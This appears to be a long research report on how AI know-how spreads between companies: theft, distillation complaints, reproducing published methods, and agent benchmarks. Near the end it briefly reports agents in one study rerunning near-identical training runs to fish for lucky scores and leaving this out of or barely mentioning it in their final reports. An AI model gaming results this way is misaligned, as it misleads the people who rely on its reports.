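The best-documented theft of AI know-how was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* summarises the evidence at trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to found another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

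The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. Raff's failures with computer clusters and the difficulties at Argonne suggest that this know-how is hard to get from papers.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that only espionage requires a link to a foreign state. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer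 sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone could build a supercomputer from the documents, so the verdict is poor evidence of how useful the documents were. Toner notes that stolen chip designs have limited value without access to the most advanced factories, and one Taiwanese company operates the great majority of these. The Soviet bomb team had a detailed description of the American design but still had to repeat most of the work. Ding might have got more use from the documents than a stranger would, because he had worked at Google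 and intended to run the new company himself.

Other thefts have involved different kinds of material. Toner says that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, and much of it could probably help to train advanced models. Developers publish very little about their data, so this theft may have passed on more of what papers leave out than Ding's did.

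A thief could also take a model's weights, which probably fill several terabytes for a leading model. The thief would then have the finished model without needing the team that trained it. These cases are only the ones somebody noticed, and more skilful thieves may have gone undetected.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers introduced the original version in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Applied to a language model, it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token:

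loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …)

Here q₁ is the teacher's probability for the first token in the vocabulary, p₁ is the student's, and so on.

An outsider who pays to use a model usually sees only the text it produces, not the full list of probabilities. Enough text largely makes up for this. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. In a thousand samples, the first appears about 700 times and the second about 300, so the ordinary training loss, averaged over those samples, is nearly equal to the formula above. The student's developers can therefore train it on the teacher's text with the same program they use for any other text. They can also have the teacher grade the student's answers or write tasks for reinforcement learning.

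The student's developers do not need to know how the teacher's developers chose their data, which experiments failed or how they rewarded good answers. Data and reinforcement learning are also the least publicly documented parts of the work, so distillation helps most there. The Glasgow physicists could not improve their own measurements by collecting Moscow's. A leading company whose advantage depends on unwritten skill is therefore less secure if it also sells access to the models that skill produced.

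Toner describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip some stages of training, but it cannot copy a whole model. The student model's developers must still pre-train a model or start from one with public weights. They also depend on the teacher model for abilities they cannot produce themselves. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and they mostly accept it when academics distil their models for research.

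### The complaints of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting, and says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies.

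A complaint that Anthropic published in September was much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
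| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax had set up a service reselling access to American models, apparently to collect its users' exchanges.

These totals overstate the amount of new training text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers its answers, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Even the largest total, Alibaba's, would come to only about 300 billion tokens if the average reply were 2,000 tokens long, roughly 1% of DeepSeek-V4's pre-training corpus. But text from a strong model can be far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, and in its own research, Anthropic found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

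In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory, as CyberScoop reported in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures.

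Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond when the state-run *Global Times* asked about an earlier complaint in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Much of the disagreement is about permission, since Anthropic forbids using Claude to train competing models in its terms and does not sell access in China. Outsiders cannot easily check who sent the requests, because the evidence is mostly account records that Anthropic holds. Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of its findings.

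How much the Chinese companies gained is also in dispute. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it supports export controls on chips, and the alternative is that Chinese companies are catching up despite the controls. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason these companies keep up, and says public information does not show how much it helps. According to a White House memo quoted by Asia Times, models made this way do not match the full performance of the original. Open models do trail closed ones by several months. Reliance on distillation would explain this lag, but so would a shortage of chips.

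### What a restriction on papers could reach

The channels differ a good deal in how fast they work and who can use them.

| Channel | Speed | Who can use it | Do publication rules affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Days to read, months or years to match the result | Anyone, but mainly teams with chips and engineers | Yes |
| Staff moves | As soon as the new employee starts work | Companies that can pay or attract them | No, but contracts and trade-secret law do |
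| Supplier advice | Days or weeks, during a project | Customers and partners | No |
| Theft | Fast to copy, uncertain to use | Insiders and hackers | No, but criminal law and security do |
| Distillation | Hours to redirect, then the time to train | Anyone who can get access to the teacher and has a model to train | No, but access rules do |

Governments are treating distillation as a separate problem. In April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible for unauthorised distillation and allow sanctions against them. A developer can also prevent most distillation by not selling the model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

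There is no good way to measure how much know-how spreads through papers, but the OPT and BLOOM notes give a rough idea. They reveal the sources of eleven main changes, two of which came from papers. The rest came from public code, advice, and trial and error, sometimes in combination. This count understates the role of papers, because both teams had already taken their basic design from the published work on GPT-3. A restriction on both papers and code would have affected more of the changes, including OPT's starting weights.

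Restricting papers would also push people towards the other channels. A company that could no longer read about a rival's method would have more reason to hire someone who knew it, so it would lose less know-how than it used to get from papers. But recruiters use a paper's author list to decide whom to approach, so withholding the paper might slow hiring a little too.

Restricting papers would probably affect only a small part of the spread of know-how among leading companies, because they can hire each other's staff and study each other's products. OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4 and o1, but open equivalents still appeared. Students, universities and small companies depend much more on public sources, as did the Brown students who replicated GPT-2. A restriction would slow these groups most when they try to build new models, but they could still download open ones.

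## Which results need only the idea, and which need the execution?

Withholding a paper works best when the paper contains the one thing its readers lack. A result is idea-limited if a competent reader can use it almost at once, because they lacked only the idea. It is execution-limited if people already know the idea or can grasp it easily, but carrying it out is hard.

Several writers have made a similar distinction. Bostrom's idea hazards are dangers that a general idea creates even without the details. Cottier's *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent as inputs to AI development. In his main report, he separates the skill of discovering such insights from that of getting a large model to train, and judges that a shortage of engineers held developers back more than a shortage of people who could discover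 insights. He also quotes Toby Shevlane, who studied how OpenAI released its models. OpenAI had assumed that the trained models were the hard part to recreate and that the papers contained little that was new. Shevlane found that some researchers thought the GPT-3 paper was the risky part, because it showed how much a developer could gain from scale.

Five questions help to place a result:

- How long is the shortest description that a competent reader could work from? A sentence or one equation suggests an idea-limited result.
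- How many decisions does the description leave to the reader? PPO's formula fits on one line, but a faithful copy of OpenAI's program takes up to 37 further details.
- What does one attempt cost? Someone who can afford a hundred attempts can find many missing details by trial.
- How soon does an attempt show whether it is working? The SmolLM3 team trained on a trillion tokens before it noticed a fault that took a few lines to fix.
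- Is success easy to recognise? A working TEA laser made the wall smoke. In the sapphire experiments, as Collins points out, a falsely high reading was much less likely than a falsely low one, so a low reading might mean either a poor crystal or a poor experiment.

When a model based on a published idea performs worse than expected, its developers often cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or they carried it out badly.

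### Chain-of-thought prompting

Users of language models often put a few solved examples before their question. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example includes the reasoning as well as the answer. If a bus starts with 40 passengers, 15 get off and 8 get on, the written reasoning might be that 40 − 15 = 25 and 25 + 8 = 33. The model then tends to write out similar reasoning for the new question before answering it. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 18%.

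This result is idea-limited by all five tests. The method takes a few sentences to explain and leaves the reader almost nothing to decide. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, so a reader could try the method the same day, for a few cents a question, and count the right answers. Later that year, researchers found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" produced much of the same improvement without any examples.

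Even so, Wei and colleagues found that the idea helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Readers could use the idea at once because OpenAI had already paid to train a large enough model and was selling access to it. In 2019, when the best-known public model was GPT-2, the same paper would have been nearly useless to them.

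### Who could use the Chinchilla ratio?

The Chinchilla paper's advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter is just as short. A team already preparing a large run could apply it by changing two numbers, without repeating any of DeepMind's experiments.

Cottier's estimate that a model with 15 billion parameters could equal GPT-3 shows what the ratio was worth. The paper's formula predicts a loss of about 2.0025 for GPT-3, and the cheapest model with the same loss would train on 1.17 trillion tokens:

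6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a third of GPT-3's compute. He estimated the cost of the final run at $290,000 for a developer with its own chips and $960,000 for one renting them.

The saving is smaller under the corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, which is approximately

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The same calculation with this formula gives about 41 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens and 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 60% of GPT-3's compute.

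The correction affects who could have benefited. By Cottier's figures, EleutherAI needed only slightly more compute than it had used on GPT-NeoX-20B to match GPT-3, and he thought that such a group could now do it if it collected enough text. By the corrected formula it would have needed twice what it had used. (Both calculations assume that models with equal loss are equally capable, which is only roughly true.)

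Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size was enough on its own only for the few organisations that already had large clusters and the engineers to run them. Everyone else lacked the means to use it at the scale where it mattered. A student with one chip could apply the ratio, but would get only a slightly better small model.

### GPT-3 was mostly execution

GPT-3 had the same general design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times as large, and OpenAI published many of its settings. Cottier estimated that publishing all the hyperparameters of such a model saves anyone copying it 8% of the total compute cost (90% confidence interval 1 to 20%), or about $440,000 for GPT-3. They would still have to pay for most of the compute and do nearly all the engineering.

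EleutherAI took its settings from GPT-3 because it could not afford to search for its own. It opened its public code repository in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, so going from the settings to a model took more than a year, and that model was much smaller than GPT-3. The work took longer because most contributors were part-time. No paper from another company could have shown EleutherAI how to fit training to its own hardware. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that every company has different hardware and has to design its training around it.

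The researchers Shevlane described still had a point. Google mainly lacked a reason to build a much larger model, which is closer to lacking an idea than to lacking skill. The same paper could therefore supply most of what Google was missing, while EleutherAI had the idea but still lacked the skill to execute it.

### The simple method behind DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's reasoning model was easy to imitate on a small scale but hard to match on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3. R1 went through several more stages, including fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions, partly because R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages.

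R1-Zero's training used rewards that a simple program can check. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The program compares a mathematics answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on test cases. It also rewards the model for marking off its reasoning from its final answer. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

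advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers, and each earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If only one is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO uses these advantages in the same kind of clipped formula as PPO. It saves computation by doing without the second model, often about as large as the first, that PPO normally needs to estimate how well an answer is likely to do.

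R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

By 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, had applied the method to the number game from the television show *Countdown*. Players combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, so a program can check any answer instantly. Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote that "it just works". The group spent less than $30, which would rent two chips for five to seven hours at two or three dollars per chip-hour.

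The team covered in The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reproduced DeepSeek's training method on one kind of puzzle, although the article reported that the team claimed to have reproduced the chatbot. The team's code page gives an example with a 3-billion-parameter model and two chips. It also credits veRL, a public library for reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's pre-trained Qwen2.5 models. With the library and models already available, the team mainly still needed the idea.

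### What the DAPO team had to add

Matching DeepSeek on a hard test took longer. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, appeared on 17 March, eight weeks after R1. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek had also used in one of its experiments, so it had a direct target. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 with that model by reinforcement learning alone. A plain implementation of GRPO reached 30%. The team then added its techniques one at a time:

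| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Also ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Also raises the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Also penalises long answers gradually | 41 |
| Also gives every token equal weight | 42 |
| Also replaces questions that have no effect | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 |

Two of these techniques deal with answers that are too long. Developers set a maximum length and normally penalize any answer that reaches it. A sound argument could therefore lose its reward just for being long, which disrupted the training. The team first left answers that reached the limit out of the calculation. It later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 20,480. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5.

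The change to clipping keeps the model from settling on one way of answering too early. With the usual setting, ε = 0.2, clipping removes any benefit from raising a token's probability by more than a fifth in one round of updates. This doesn't constrain a token with a probability of 0.9, since a fifth more would exceed 1, but it limits a token at 0.01 to about 0.012. In the team's early runs, common tokens crowded out rare ones until the model's answers to some questions were nearly identical. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2 and raised the upper one to 0.28. Over ten rounds, a rare token could then become about twelve times as likely, compared with six times before.

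GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in an answer of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in an answer of 1,000. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers and received almost no penalty for long, repetitive ones. DAPO weights tokens equally by averaging over all the tokens in the group at once. This added only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

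The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing questions that have no effect on training. If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. Such questions become more common as the model improves. DAPO discards them and draws new ones until the batch is full.

The exam has 30 questions, so the gap between 30% and 47% is about five questions. DAPO's lead over DeepSeek is only about one question, although the team averaged results over 32 attempts to reduce the effect of luck. The team added the techniques in a single order, so the table does not show how much each would help alone.

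The team also could not know whether DeepSeek had used the same techniques. It suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details, and some evidence supports this. The paper's original description of R1-Zero's training gives no values for the clipping range, learning rate or batch size. It gives the formula for whole answers without explaining how to average over tokens. A later version credits Zhibin Gou, a DeepSeek researcher, with proposing "a large PPO clipping strategy" and showing its significance. DeepSeek had evidently learned that the usual clipping range was too tight, which the DAPO team then had to rediscover.

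The team also had poor feedback. It could not rely on a rising reward on the training questions as a sign of progress, because that reward often had little to do with accuracy on new ones. It also found that small differences in data or settings could lead to large differences in the result. Both problems were less severe for the Berkeley group, because it could rerun its puzzle for $30.

People who only wanted a good model of this size could ignore this. DeepSeek had also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on text generated by R1, and that version scored 72.6%, far above both reinforcement learning results. Anyone could download the fine-tuned model on the day the paper came out.

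### What did the announcement of o1 give away?

DeepSeek had worked from much less than a paper. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which presented o1 on 12 September 2024, explained that the model had learned to use a chain of thought through reinforcement learning, and that its results kept improving with more training and more computation when answering. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the data.

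OpenAI published several of o1's full chains of thought as examples, but hid the model's chains of thought from users. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and keeping open the option of monitoring the model's thoughts. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning.

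About four months later, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the same mathematics exam, slightly above the newest version of o1. It came fairly close to o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scoring 71.5% against the 77.3% that OpenAI had announced for o1.

A rival could have learned several things from the announcement. Researchers had been trying to improve reasoning with reinforcement learning, with models that grade each step of a solution, and with programs that search through many possible solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that none of this work had matched o1, and the announcement pointed to reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 1,000 attempts raised o1's result from 74% to 93%, a much smaller gain than the one from 12% to 74%, so most of the improvement did not depend on generating many answers and picking one. The charts of steady gains also gave a company a reason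 to pay for a large run, much as knowing that the helium–neon laser worked gave Collins's physicist a reason to keep adjusting it.

Even with the hint, DeepSeek also tried grading each step and searching through solutions, and it listed both among its unsuccessful attempts.

There are other explanations for DeepSeek's speed. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and had already used it to train models on mathematics. By the end of the year it had also finished DeepSeek-V3, a much better starting model. The starting model matters because GRPO cannot learn from a question that the model always gets wrong, as every advantage is then zero. DeepSeek attributes the result to the potential of the pre-trained model, together with hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

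OpenAI's earlier models may have helped indirectly. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them on purpose. Those answers could have passed on some ability, but probably not much of o1's reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden.

Other companies also produced reasoning models in these months. Alibaba and Google released early versions before the end of 2024, and Moonshot described its own in January 2025. They may all have been responding to o1. Pre-trained models may also have recently become good enough for the method to work, in which case several companies would have found it at about the same time even without o1.

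OpenAI's announcement probably saved DeepSeek some months of doubt about where to put its effort, but it cannot explain most of the achievement. Every AI laboratory could read it, yet only a handful had anything comparable four months later. Those few already had strong pre-trained models and engineers who could run reinforcement learning on them. For them, the method OpenAI had withheld turned out to be simple and not very hard to find. Generalising from this to other secrets would be risky, because simple methods are the kind that rivals find quickly.

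### One scale or several?

For the most part, the two classes are the ends of a scale, and results move along it as tools improve. DAPO's techniques took a well-equipped team weeks to work out, but it published its code and data along with the paper. By October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) could cover the main changes in a short appendix. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains them in a few paragraphs as ordinary background.

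Those summaries still leave some room for error. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes DAPO as averaging at the level of each question, while *Learning from Hard Prompts* describes a single average over all tokens. Two programmers who each read a different one of these papers might write different programs, but DAPO's code is public, so they could check it in minutes.

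Whether a result is idea-limited or execution-limited depends on who is trying to reproduce it and when. In January 2025, R1's method was idea-limited for a student applying it to a number puzzle with a public software library, but execution-limited for a company trying to match DeepSeek's score with a 32-billion-parameter model. A year later, the company would have had much less to work out.

A single scale is too simple, though, because a result can do well on one of the five tests and badly on another. Chain-of-thought prompting and the Chinchilla ratio are about equally easy to state, but one attempt at chain-of-thought prompting costs a few cents, while one attempt to match GPT-3 using the Chinchilla ratio costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Better software and fuller papers leave readers with fewer decisions to make, but they do little to lower the price of chips. The cost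 of matching any fixed result falls over time, as it has for GPT-2. However, frontier developers keep moving to larger runs, so their newest results can remain more than most readers can afford to reproduce, even when the description is complete.

Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that a small experiment mostly requires time to write the code. If so, tools that write code could make most small results usable almost as soon as someone reads about them. The researchers also said that some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so a reader of a large-scale result might still have to pay for a large run to find out whether the idea works.

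## Can AI systems supply what a paper leaves out?

A reader without access to an experienced engineer might now use an AI agent, a program in which a language model writes code, runs it, and uses the output to choose the next step. Researchers have tested how well agents reproduce results from written descriptions. The agents do best when they can fill a gap in the description by running a small program many times, which is not possible when training a large model.

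### Rebuilding conference papers from the text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 20 papers that the ICML conference highlighted in 2024. Each agent got one paper, a list of clarifications from its authors, and up to 12 hours on one modest chip. It could browse the internet but not see the authors' code. The researchers then reran the agent's program on a fresh machine, so the agent could not get credit by typing in the published numbers.

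For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors drew up a list of requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. Some cover only whether the right code exists, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it met, so an agent can score 20% without fully replicating any paper. A language model graded the attempts because a human expert needs tens of hours per paper. In a separate test, the model agreed with human graders 83% of the time.

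| Model | Score, standard agent (%) | Score, agent that could not stop early (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

All the models except Claude often stopped long before the time limit, either because they treated the work as finished or because they hit a problem they could not solve. Making o1 continue nearly doubled its score.

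Eight machine learning PhD students and graduates tried some of the same papers. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. They could use ChatGPT and other assistants, and they worked on papers they had been confident of replicating, but they still met fewer than half of the requirements.

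These scores are hard to apply to an outsider who has only the paper, because everyone in this test was given the authors' clarifications in advance. Raff found that a reply from the authors was the best predictor of whether a paper could be reproduced.

When the researchers graded only whether o1 had written the right code, it scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full list. It was evidently better at writing plausible code than at reproducing the published results with it.

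These models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are a starting point and don't show what agents can do today. Higher scores on the same papers should also be interpreted with care, because the code for nearly all of the papers is online and may be in newer models' training data.

### What is a fuller description worth?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks out of the successive records. In each one, an agent started with the program behind one record and tried to match the next. Its score was

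share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes has recovered half of the improvement.

The researchers varied what they told the agent about the change: nothing, pseudocode (the program's steps in semi-formal language), a prose description, a short imitation of a research paper, or some combination. The results below are for o3-mini, which generally did best, and the ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

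| Hint | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| None | under 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Prose description | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

For this model, the short paper helped little or not at all, while pseudocode at least doubled the score. The other models did not follow the same pattern, so these results do not show that prose is safe to publish and pseudocode is not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did better with the short paper than with pseudocode. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to make complicated changes and broke the program. No model recovered half of the improvement on average, even with all three hints.

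Extra documentation could also make results worse. One record depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that may have been newer than the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini a guide to it, the share recovered on that task fell from 10% to 6%.

A longer test produced the most worrying result for anyone hoping to build a large model this way. The researchers had o3-mini work through the records in order, starting each time from its own previous program instead of the human one. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement and about 20% of the second. By the third, its program was no faster than the human record it was supposed to beat. It had recovered about 60% of the second improvement when it started from the human program, so the shortcomings of its own earlier work were holding it back. Building a language model also involves a series of steps, and the faults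 of each carry over to the next.

Agents have since begun to contribute to the speedrun itself. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts four recent improvements tagged as AI-assisted. It also lists deeper contributions from people, such as the Muon optimizer, which cut training time by 21%.

### Finding the missing decisions in other people's code

In the speedrun, people had already written down what the agent needed to know. *What Papers Don't Tell You* is about the harder case, in which the agent has to look for it. The paper starts from a formal definition with four levels of resources:

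- R₀ is the paper itself.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- R₂ adds what the agent observes when it runs its own attempt.
- R₃ adds code from similar papers across the field, and the results of reproducing them.

A decision counts as tacit knowledge if the agent cannot settle it from R₀ but can settle it from R₃. It is relational if R₁ is enough, somatic if the agent also needs R₂, and collective if the agent needs R₃.

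The terms "relational", "somatic" and "collective" come from Collins, but their meanings have changed. For Collins, somatic knowledge requires a human body and collective knowledge requires living in a society. Fixing a program by reading its error messages requires neither. Collins would probably call most of these decisions relational, because a person could have written them down.

The definition also depends on the agent. A better agent might work out more from the paper alone, so the same paper would contain less tacit knowledge. It might also find decisions in other people's code that weaker agents could not recover, which would increase the amount.

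The system built on this definition has three steps:

1. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code, and the system keeps the most relevant. The agent works out which parts of their code it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it must write itself, then assembles a first version.
2. The agent runs the program, compares the results with those in the paper, changes the code and tries again.
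3. Beforehand, the system has reproduced groups of similar papers and written notes on patterns that recurred in about half of a group and improved results on other papers. The agent uses these notes to revise its program.

The test covered 40 recent papers on recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (the study of networks). It measured the gap between the scores of the agent's program and the official one, as a percentage of the larger score. A program that failed to run counted as 100%. The new system's gap averaged 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best existing system and about 66% and 80% for two general-purpose coding agents. All four used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the improvement came from what the model was given and how it was organised. The new system's gap ranged from 3% in long-range forecasting to 25% in spotting anomalies.

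The researchers also removed one part at a time:

| Version | Gap, recommendation (%) | Gap, time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Without comparing components with earlier code | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| Without notes from similar papers | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Without selecting the most relevant papers | 44.3 | 47.7 |
| Without running the program and correcting it | 49.6 | 52.3 |

Running the program mattered most. This is cheap for a recommendation system and very expensive for a large language model.

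An agent that can see the published score may also reach it by making different decisions from the original authors, so a small gap does not prove that it recovered theirs. Somewhat reassuringly, experts who read the code rated it 8.5 out of 10 for how faithfully and completely it followed the paper, compared with 6.2 for the best existing system.

The notes from the third step may matter most for spreading know-how. One model's notes also helped four other models, and notes from a smaller model helped larger ones. Once one agent has worked out a field's unwritten habits, other agents can therefore use its notes instead of starting over, much as programmers could use the public list of PPO's details.

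All of this depends on the field sharing its code. In recommendation and time series, more than 70% of the first version was reused or adapted from earlier programs. If a paper from a secretive laboratory builds mainly on the laboratory's own unpublished work, an agent would have little to reuse. The system had also practised on 191 papers from the same three fields.

*Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes a workflow in which an agent turns each chosen claim into a target and must save evidence for every target before the job counts as finished. In 12 runs on four papers about scientific applications of machine learning, agents matched all 158 targets. But the agents set the targets themselves, and runs on the same paper differed in how they divided it into targets, what rules they applied for accepting evidence, and how close they came to the published numbers. The results are good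 evidence that agents can complete such a job, but weaker evidence that they match a paper closely.

### When the agent does not have the paper

Comparing agents that have a paper with agents that don't can show what the paper adds. Owen and Bye (2026) come close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Their test used SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 chip-hours each and no internet access. They asked each model to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method by as much as SDPO did.

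Neither technique came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and after correcting for this the figure was 15%. Sol seems to have copied older methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the paper's original results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them.

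This is only one technique, but it is a direct example of a paper not being enough, because the models fell short even with the idea, a working starting program and plenty of chips.

Checking the agents' work was also a problem. Both original models repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the chance of getting a good score by luck. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol did not mention its own at all. A skilled researcher can catch this by reading the logs, but a team that relies on an agent because it lacks such a researcher might believe the report, just as Leahy believed his copy of GPT-2 was as good as the original.

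A second study separates engineering from research more clearly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded the two results and rejected both.

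### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers have tidied up, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the jobs that its own staff give to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

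Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Monitoring took up much of the OPT engineers' time, and papers hardly describe how to do it. A new team could probably now hand a good part of it to an agent. It would be riskier to let the agent decide how far back to restart training after a loss spike, a decision the K2-Horizon team still left to people.

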